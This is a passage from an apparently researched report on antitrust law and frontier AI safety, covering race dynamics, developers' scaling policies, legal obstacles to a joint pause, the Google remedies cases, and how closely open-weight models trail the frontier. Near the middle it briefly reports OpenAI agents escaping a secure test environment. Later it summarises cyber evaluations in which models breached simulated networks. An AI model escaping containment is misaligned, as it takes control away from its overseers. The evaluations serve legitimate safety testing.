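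This argument holds up fairly well even if they are wrong about monopoly. Standards stop racing competitors from undercutting each other on safety, and if one company wins, they replace the pressure customers could once apply by leaving. So far the frontier has not narrowed to one company. In March 2026 a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, said the country was blessed with at least five frontier labs whose models leapfrogged each other every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). This competition is good for customers, but in the race model, having several closely matched teams with public test scores is among the most dangerous arrangements.

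### What the developers' own policies promise

If the race model is roughly right, developers should promise more caution when they are well ahead and less when rivals are close. Anthropic's safety policy has moved in this direction.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated a public commitment from 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July that year, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, adding that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It replaces the old commitment with three that depend on competitors:

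- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument themselves, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
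- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily delay.

The commitment about having a lead closely resembles the model's rule for public capabilities, under which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The promises to match careful competitors describe a race to the top, which the model doesn't include.

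The policy still includes some unconditional promises. For example, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons. The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is much wider for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that every developer of such AI show that even users backed by top-tier states could not cause a catastrophe with its models, including by stealing the weights. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results.

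Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. An executive objected more bluntly to making unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

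The argument about pace could be right, but every developer that considers itself more careful than the rest could use it to justify carrying on. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it loosened its commitment in anticipation of what competitors might do.

OpenAI had adopted a narrower exception earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI has since said the framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

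These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the minimum safeguards they require depend on how weak the other developer's are. If a competitor released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the clause with only slightly better ones, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change.

Similar reasoning is common in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed safety thresholds could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose frameworks consider how much risk their models add beyond that already posed by competitors' models. It also notes that a company may not know enough about a competitor's safeguards to make that comparison. Two companies could each underestimate the other's precautions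 and needlessly reduce their own.

The evidence on release timing is more mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That fits the race model, but OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, so the shorter reviews were not necessarily worse. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its Claude Mythos model from public release after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to ProMarket, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access so they could fix their systems first.

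Anthropic did not sell Mythos immediately, as a company concerned only with winning the race would have done. But the race model also predicts more caution from a developer with a large lead, and by Anthropic's account Mythos was far ahead of existing models. Developers clearly consider their competitors when they set precautions. Whether five competitors are more dangerous than two is much less clear, because the frontier has had several developers throughout the period.

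### How a break-up turns a decision into an agreement

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Teams that coordinate in these ways might also agree to take more precautions than they would in an open race. A break-up would make much of this coordination legally harder.

Suppose a developer has two research divisions, and a test finds that one of its models can plan a serious cyberattack. The chief executive can order both divisions to stop training similar models. After a break-up, the two would be competitors and would have to agree with each other to stop. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In Copperweld (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under that section.

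Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause might be one of them because competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products are restricting output.

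The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a company that stops alone may fall behind. A formal agreement to pause together carries the most risk. An intermediate design is easier to defend: each company signs a separate contract with an auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Felstead notes that the features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help prove that the companies made an agreement.

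Safety may not be a good defence against an antitrust claim. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored AI pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall on outsiders. But a company would face years of litigation, and possibly triple damages, before it knew whether the court agreed.

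Many kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk than a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, shared alignment methods and pooled computing power. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research the more lenient rule-of-reason test, but the Act does not cover agreements to restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which sets out its view of a proposed arrangement. The department issued several quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

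Companies have had little official guidance since the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidelines in February 2026. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

Even the release of Mythos to selected companies carries some legal risk. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, argues that a court could see it as a group refusal to deal with the companies left out. Google, which competes with Anthropic, could secure its browser before smaller browser makers got the same help. Singh wants the Justice Department to check how long the exclusivity lasts and whether security requires it.

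If a court broke up an AI developer, its decree could specify what the successor companies may share. After 1984, the government similarly let competing telephone companies work through a joint centre to restore service. But that centre handled emergencies and repairs, not the timing of product releases. The decree also might not protect the successors from lawsuits by people who were not party to it.

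### The carmakers' decree of 1969

American carmakers' joint work on air pollution is the best historical warning about safety cooperation, though people disagree about what to learn from it. The companies began the work in 1953, when smog was a serious problem in Los Angeles, and agreed in 1955 to share pollution-control patents without royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used the programme to delay pollution controls by agreeing that none would move ahead of the others.

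The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree prohibited agreements to hold back pollution controls and ended the royalty-free patent arrangement. It also restricted exchanges of confidential technical information and joint submissions to regulators about emission standards.

On one reading, the decree ended a cartel that presented itself as a public service. Because the carmakers shared their patents for free, none of them could gain much by inventing a better device. Competitors outside the group twice undercut the carmakers' claims that they could not do better. In 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from four outside manufacturers, the carmakers found that they could fit controls to the 1966 models. In the early 1970s, Honda showed that its new engine could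 meet strict U.S. standards that the large American carmakers had said were out of reach.

On the other reading, the decree discouraged useful research just when carmakers most needed it. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars, and the companies had to work on the same difficult chemistry separately. This was especially hard on American Motors, whose research budget was much smaller. Similar worries that antitrust law discouraged joint research later led Congress to pass the 1984 law that became the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

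The evidence for collusion is stronger than the evidence that the decree delayed clean cars, although no court tested either claim at trial. By the 1975 model year, the companies had put catalytic converters in most new American cars without the joint programme. But the decree may have contributed little to that, because the new law would have forced them to act anyway.

Later car cases support both concerns. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to stricter emission limits than the federal government planned. It dropped the investigation within months, but the episode could still have discouraged other companies from making voluntary safety agreements.

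For AI, it matters whether an agreement delays a dangerous product or the protection against it. The carmakers allegedly agreed to delay a safeguard, whereas AI developers who agree to pause training delay the dangerous product. A common safety standard that sets a minimum prevents corner-cutting, but if developers also agree not to exceed it, they delay better safeguards, as the carmakers allegedly did.

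### The 2026 dispute over a slowdown

The legal question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least allow them, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

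Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The suit looks weak on the evidence so far. Courts usually require more than similar public statements to infer an agreement, and general support for slowing down doesn't specify who would stop what, or when. It would also be difficult to prove how much a subscriber lost because a future model was late. But the suit supports Felstead's point about deterrence, since the companies were sued within a week of discussing a slowdown in public. Each company remains free to pause on its own. Later that month, Fortune reported that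 OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped a secure test environment.

The request for an exemption had some support in Congress, where senators tried to attach one to defence legislation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile, and accused the companies of digging a "moat", business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations.

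A voluntary pause among the leading companies would do little by itself to protect their position, because everyone else could use the time to catch up. It would protect them much better if combined with regulations that smaller companies could not afford to follow. That may be why FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both regulation and protection from antitrust law, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson does not oppose all official guidance on cooperation, and he dissented when the FTC withdrew its guidelines in 2024.

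In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, call the exemption request a ruse but propose holding safety talks under government supervision. An official in the room could keep prices, customers and ordinary launch plans off the agenda, and a written record would help a court tell a safety measure from a cartel. This seems better than a general exemption or leaving the companies to guess what the law allows. But it needs a government willing to supervise, and President Trump had already dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

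## What a court or regulator could order against a frontier AI developer

Before an American court can break up an AI developer or make it share its technology, the government must define a market and prove that the company has monopoly power in it and gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals. Being large or ahead of competitors is not enough. The court must then fit the remedy to the violation. The government's case against Google, which is also a frontier AI developer, went through all these steps over its search engine. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained his choice of remedies in his *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025.

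### The legal steps

A market consists of products that customers treat as substitutes, and the outcome of a case can depend on which products the judge includes. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had monopoly power in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results, but not in search advertising as a whole, which includes ads on sites such as Amazon. In November 2025 another federal judge rejected the FTC's case against Meta, mainly because he thought TikTok and YouTube competed with Facebook and Instagram. An AI case would start with a similar dispute over whether the market was consumer chatbots, coding tools, model access sold to software companies, or something broader that included search.

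Courts usually infer monopoly power from a large and lasting market share that newcomers cannot easily erode. In a 1945 ruling on aluminium, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough, 60% or 64% was doubtful and 33% was too little. Google had 89% of general search in 2020 and nearly 95% on mobile devices.

A high market share is not illegal in itself, but Google broke the law by paying phone makers, carriers and browser companies billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. About half of all US searches went through these defaults, which left rivals with too few users and too little data to improve.

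Refusing to help a competitor is much harder to challenge in court. Several states complained that Google's advertising tool offered features for Google's own ads that it withheld from Microsoft's, but Mehta held that Google had no duty to deal with Microsoft. He was following Supreme Court precedent, including *Trinko* (2004), in which the Court rejected a claim that the telephone company Verizon had given rivals poor access to its local network. The Court reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment, requires judges to set prices and terms, and may help competitors collude.

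A monopolist generally has no duty to deal with a rival, with a narrow exception if it ends a profitable arrangement in order to harm that rival. An AI developer that had never sold access to its best model would therefore probably have no antitrust duty to start. Cutting off an existing customer is riskier. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding company, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and had strong competitors, so an antitrust claim would probably have failed, but a monopolist that did the same would find it harder to defend itself.

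Once the government has proved that a company broke antitrust law, a court can order the company to share things it was previously free to withhold. Microsoft had to disclose technical interfaces after its antitrust case, although its refusal to disclose them had played no part in the finding against it. A court could likewise order an AI developer to share data because it had signed illegal exclusive contracts.

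A conduct remedy only has to be a reasonable way of undoing the effects of the violation. For a structural remedy, such as a break-up, the appeals judges in the Microsoft case required a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Google argued that the government must prove Google would have lost its monopoly without the contracts at issue. Judge Mehta rejected that test because nobody can reconstruct how a technology market would have developed, but he still applied the stricter Microsoft standard to a break-up.

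### Is any AI developer dominant?

Market dominance is clearest in chips. By most estimates, Nvidia had more than 80% of 2025 sales of the data-centre processors that train and run AI models, though sales figures can miss chips that companies such as Google design for themselves. A case against Nvidia would concern its chips and the software that ties customers to them, not a frontier model.

Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the world cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. None of these shares is close to a monopoly. The cloud companies may have more influence over AI than their market shares alone would give them, because they own stakes in developers that also depend on them for computing power.

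Companies that buy access to models have switched suppliers quickly. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of this spending in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Two years earlier, it had put OpenAI's share at 50%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has an interest in reporting a high share for it, but the fall in OpenAI's share is evidence against a lasting monopoly.

OpenAI comes closest to dominance in consumer assistants. According to evidence in the search case, OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, against 7% for Google's Gemini and 3% for Claude. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI more than 200 million, Gemini 140 million, Grok 75 million, DeepSeek 50 million and Perplexity 30 million. By these estimates, ChatGPT had about 70% of the six assistants' combined queries.

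These figures are old for such a fast-moving market, so they are weak evidence of who was dominant in late 2026. They also measure different things. A count of chatbot users leaves out people who read AI answers on a search page, and a count of queries gives a free request for a joke the same weight as a day of paid programming work. None of the figures measures how easily customers could switch if ChatGPT became more expensive or less reliable, which is what a court would most need to know.

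Sales are also a poor measure of capability, because a developer could keep its strongest model for internal use and have a large technical lead that its market share did not reflect. Such a lead might matter a great deal for safety, but antitrust law addresses power over customers and competitors. On the available evidence, no developer has a monopoly in frontier models, and the outcome of a case about consumer assistants would be uncertain.

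### The search remedies

The Justice Department and the states asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and possibly its Android operating system after five years. He refused both. Google had not used its ownership of either product to impose the illegal restrictions, and the quality of its search engine had also contributed a lot to its monopoly. The government's own economist expected a sale of Chrome to move only about 7% of the market to rivals. More than 80% of Chrome's users lived outside the United States, and the case covered only the U.S. market.

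Mehta also doubted that Chrome would work well on its own. The browser relied on Google for account sign-in, data storage, automatic updates, warnings about dangerous websites and other security services. The head of Chrome testified that it would be worse and less secure if it were separated from Google. She had an interest in the outcome, but her concern was specific enough to check, and Mehta found that the government had not answered it.

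Google instead had to stop signing exclusive contracts and give "qualified competitors" some of the data behind its search engine. This includes data about its web index and how users interact with results, but not its advertising data. It must also supply these competitors with search results and text ads while they build their own systems. The order lasts six years.

The conditions for receiving data are the closest thing in the ruling to a safety exception. According to Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* of 5 December 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), a recipient must meet data-security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, show a real plan to compete and pose no risk to US national security.

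Google also wanted each recipient to requalify every year, because a company could obtain the data and then abandon its plan to compete. The government called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits. Mehta sided with Google because an audit might find a problem only after the damage was done. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to a model that a recipient could copy in an afternoon, although requalification cannot recover a copy either.

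A five-member technical committee advises on who qualifies, and the government plaintiffs enforce the order. The committee must include expertise in software, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security. Those skills suit the protection of search records, but a committee judging whether a recipient might misuse a frontier model would also need people who understand cyberattacks and biological weapons.

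### How generative AI entered the case

No witness at the 2023 Google search trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. At the remedies hearing in spring 2025, an Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were using chatbots. Judge Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

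Some of the remedies in the Google search case extend to AI products. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Gemini, and AI companies such as OpenAI can qualify for Google's search data. But the final judgment covers only AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, so it would not cover a specialised model for designing proteins, for example.

Competition in AI also gave Mehta a reason for restraint. He refused the government's request to stop Google from favouring its own AI on Android and in its other products, partly because Meta, Microsoft and xAI all promoted their AI through products they owned, and a ban on Google alone would put it at a disadvantage in a highly competitive field. But he did not accept that AI had already restored competition in search, because no new distributor had made Bing its default after Microsoft added AI to it.

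One abandoned proposal would have directly affected two frontier developers, Google and Anthropic. In November 2024 the government asked for an order making Google sell its investments in AI companies, including a minority stake in Anthropic worth billions of dollars. Anthropic objected that the sale would harm its ability to compete and strengthen its larger rivals, which it named, according to VOA, as OpenAI and Microsoft.

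The government dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments in March 2025. Mintz (2025), a law firm, quotes its explanation that evidence gathered for the hearing showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The government instead asked that Google give advance notice of such investments. Judge Mehta refused that too, because no acquisition had been part of the violation. The dispute concerned only competition and funding, and on those grounds Anthropic's objection was probably right, because forcing a major investor out of a smaller developer can leave the market more concentrated.

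### The ad tech remedies

In April 2025 a second court found that Google also held illegal monopolies in the technology that places ads on websites. The Justice Department asked Judge Leonie Brinkema to make Google sell its advertising exchange, AdX, and proposed separating the tool that publishers use to manage their ad space. On 2 September 2026 she refused to order any sale. She also declined to make Google publish the code that runs its ad auctions, according to *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026).

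Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, criticises the ruling but usefully explains why Brinkema did not order a break-up. She thought that a break-up would be complex, that no buyer had committed to a purchase, and that conduct remedies could achieve the same result. She also considered that AI might disrupt advertising on the open web. For six years, rather than the fifteen the government had requested, Google must let competing exchanges work with its publisher tool on the same terms as its own exchange. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance.

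The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) recounts that the department's lawyers had earlier warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. The same problem would arise if a court ordered an AI developer to serve competitors equally. The developer could give them slightly slower responses or a slightly worse version of a model, and a monitor would have to test continuously to notice.

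Advocates of break-ups disagree about who is to blame for these defeats. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), accused both judges of cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, blamed enforcers for bringing too little engineering evidence. He asked why separating Google's advertising software should be so hard if AI is as good at rewriting code as Google claims.

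Kshirsagar has the better argument, because Mehta repeatedly pointed to gaps in the government's evidence. Better coding tools should make future separations cheaper. But Chrome also depended on servers, security teams and a constant supply of data from the rest of Google, and rewriting code does not replace those. A frontier AI developer whose products all rely on one research group and one set of training computers would be hard to break up for the same reason.

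### The appeals

Both sides have appealed the search ruling and jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google wants the monopoly finding overturned, arguing that it competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The government wants the court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states say Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its illegal gains (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

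Google has appealed in the advertising case too. In September the Justice Department left open whether it would challenge the court's refusal to order a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The government has failed in all three of its recent attempts to break up large technology companies, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come (Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*).

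### Matching the remedy to an AI developer's violation

A developer that had done nothing more than train the best model would not face an antitrust remedy. If it had paid phone makers to exclude other assistants, the search case suggests a ban on such contracts and perhaps a duty to share usage data. If it had used one dominant product to force customers to take another, the advertising case suggests a duty to make its products interoperable with competitors'. Divestiture would be most likely if the developer had bought a competitor, since courts are most willing to undo an illegal acquisition and the two businesses may still be easy to separate.

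An order to publish model weights would be very hard to win. In the Microsoft case, several states asked the court to make the company publish the source code of its Internet Explorer browser. The courts treated this as a structural remedy, even though it would not have broken up the company, and rejected it because the states had not met the stricter causation test for such remedies. Judge Brinkema also refused to order Google to open its auction code. A judge would probably consider releasing a developer's most valuable model at least as drastic as releasing either company's code.

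### The HPE and Juniper licence

A settlement can include terms that a court would not impose in a contested ruling, because the company agrees to them. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for businesses, behind Cisco. The parties settled in June, days before trial. HPE agreed to sell a small part of its wireless business and to auction a licence to the source code of Juniper's Mist AIOps, software that uses AI to find and fix network faults.

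The licence was perpetual and non-exclusive, and its terms allowed for technical support and the transfer of some staff, so it offered know-how as well as code, like parts of the 1956 IBM decree. This makes it a closer model for a compulsory licence of AI technology than the Google orders, though network-management software is far less dangerous than a frontier model.

Axios reported in July 2025 that US intelligence officials had encouraged the settlement over HPE's merger with Juniper, arguing that blocking the merger would weaken American companies competing with China's Huawei. As with Bell in the 1950s, officials used national security to defend the size of an American company. The reported argument did not concern what a buyer might do with Juniper's code.

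The department dismissed two senior antitrust officials that July, and one of them later alleged that lobbyists had improperly influenced the settlement. A group of states asked the court to reject the settlement. Judge P. Casey Pitts was sceptical at first and suggested that the sale might have been designed to "create the appearance" of a structural remedy (Cooney, 2026, *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete*). He approved the settlement in August 2026, praising the states for exposing "machinations" at the department but finding that they had not shown the terms to be against the public interest.

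HPE had completed the purchase more than a year earlier, because the Tunney Act does not make merging companies wait for the judge's decision. The case suggests that public review can reveal how officials reached a settlement but will rarely change it. If an AI developer and the Justice Department agreed on a licence with weak security terms, a judge might well criticise the terms and still approve them.

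### Powers in the EU and the UK

European regulators can act more easily in some ways. They can decide a case without first persuading a court, although companies can appeal. Two of the five main regimes below let a regulator impose duties without proof of illegal conduct, and a third requires only that a market is working badly.

| Regime | What the authority must show | What it can order | How safety can come in |
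| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Sherman Act, section 2 | Monopoly power and exclusionary conduct | Conduct remedies, or structural ones on stronger proof | The judge can weigh harm to the public |
| EU rules on abuse of dominance | Dominance and abuse | Either kind of remedy, and fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | The company can defend a refusal on security grounds |
| EU Digital Markets Act | That a large platform is a "gatekeeper" | Fixed duties, and structural remedies for repeated violations | The company can protect its product's integrity, and the Commission can grant exemptions for public security |
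| UK digital markets regime | That a company has "strategic market status" | Tailored conduct rules and wider interventions, including separation | The company can argue that benefits to users outweigh the harm |
| UK market investigations | That features of a market harm competition | Almost any remedy, including divestiture | Ministers can intervene on national-security grounds |

European law also more readily requires a dominant company to deal with others. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled against Google for keeping an electric-car charging app off Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that opens a platform to outside developers may have to make their apps work with it, unless doing so would endanger the platform's integrity or security. An AI developer could use that defence against a request for access, but would have to support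 it with evidence.

The European Commission may order a structural remedy for abuse only if no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. It has rarely ordered a structural remedy. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology and took the preliminary view that only a sale of part of the business would end Google's conflict of interest. A year later, Judge Brinkema reached the opposite conclusion about much the same business.

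The Digital Markets Act covers a fixed list of services, which includes search engines, virtual assistants, operating systems and cloud computing but not AI models. It can apply to AI within a listed service, and in January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must let competing AI services use Android features available to Gemini. A company that only sells access to a model would probably fall outside the act, unless the Commission classed its chatbot as a virtual assistant or a search engine.

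The British regime is more flexible because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can define the activity it wants to regulate. In October 2025 it gave Google strategic market status in general search. The decision covered the AI answers in Google's results but left out the Gemini assistant for now. The CMA also has an older and stronger power to investigate whole markets. In 2009 its predecessor, the Competition Commission, used that power to make the airport operator BAA sell three airports, including Gatwick and Stansted, without accusing it of breaking the law. In principle, the CMA could order the sale of an AI developer's British business in the same way, but it would have little practical control over a laboratory in California.

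### No required safety review

None of these regimes requires an authority to test what a recipient could do with an AI system before ordering a company to hand it over. An American judge may consider safety, because the Supreme Court has said since 1911 that antitrust remedies should harm the public as little as possible. European and British officials can use the exceptions in the table. But in each case somebody has to raise the danger, usually the company resisting the order.

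Other laws would catch some dangerous transfers. A US government committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, and Britain has a similar system that specifically covers AI. These reviews focus mainly on who is buying, so they would do little about a careless domestic buyer or a licensee whose security was too weak to prevent theft.

Bills in the US Congress could fill part of this gap. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three main proposals in December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would set up a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm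 their models cause. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block individual models it found dangerous, but would set no binding federal safety standards for developers in general.

These proposals would regulate AI without changing antitrust remedies, so a judge would still decide whether to break up a developer or order a licence. They would give that judge an expert agency to consult, which Mehta did not have. Schiff's bill would also require a successor company to get approval for its own advanced models. Whether a court-ordered transfer of existing weights to a competitor counted as a release would depend on the final wording. Congress could settle this by requiring the new regulator to review any such transfer first.

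## How frontier AI capability spreads without any remedy

A remedy speeds proliferation only if a dangerous capability reaches people sooner, or reaches more people, than it would without the remedy. Much of this spread already happens without one. Several companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these trail the best closed models by months. If an open-weight model would match a developer's best system in six months, an order to hand over that system would make the capability available at most six months sooner.

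### Measuring the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the day a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day that a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a combined index of tests:

lag at release = date the weights became public − date a closed model first reached that score

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model was released in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

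The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a stronger open-weight model comes out, so measuring it on release day gives its lowest value. If the next leading open-weight model came 90 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag over that period would average 109 days, which is the 64-day lag at release plus half of the 90 days.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead averages the lag over every day. It found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by a mean of four months over the period from January to late May 2026. This figure counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better, given the noise in the scores. The mean lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score.

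Both methods probably understate the gap. They cover only released models, and developers may have stronger unreleased ones. Open-weight developers also seem to tune their models more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

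### Why the lag differs by task

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the hacking ability of closed models with that of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it only got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

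Other testers disagree about whether hacking skills spread faster or slower than other capabilities. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, puts the model about six months behind overall but only four months behind on hacking. Epoch AI found the opposite with the next version, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for hacking than Epoch's general estimate of four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task a model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

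A model only a few months behind the frontier can lack dangerous capabilities that frontier models have. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 browser-hacking tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Still, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before.

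The best closed models have since improved further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off for the test. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, they will be able to do the same sometime in 2027. But AISI had cautioned earlier in the year that past lags don't predict how quickly open-weight models will match a sudden jump in capability.

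### Distillation

One shortcut for open-weight developers is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, where it can get it), and trains its own model to respond the same way. The developer has no access to the stronger model's weights, and still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it.

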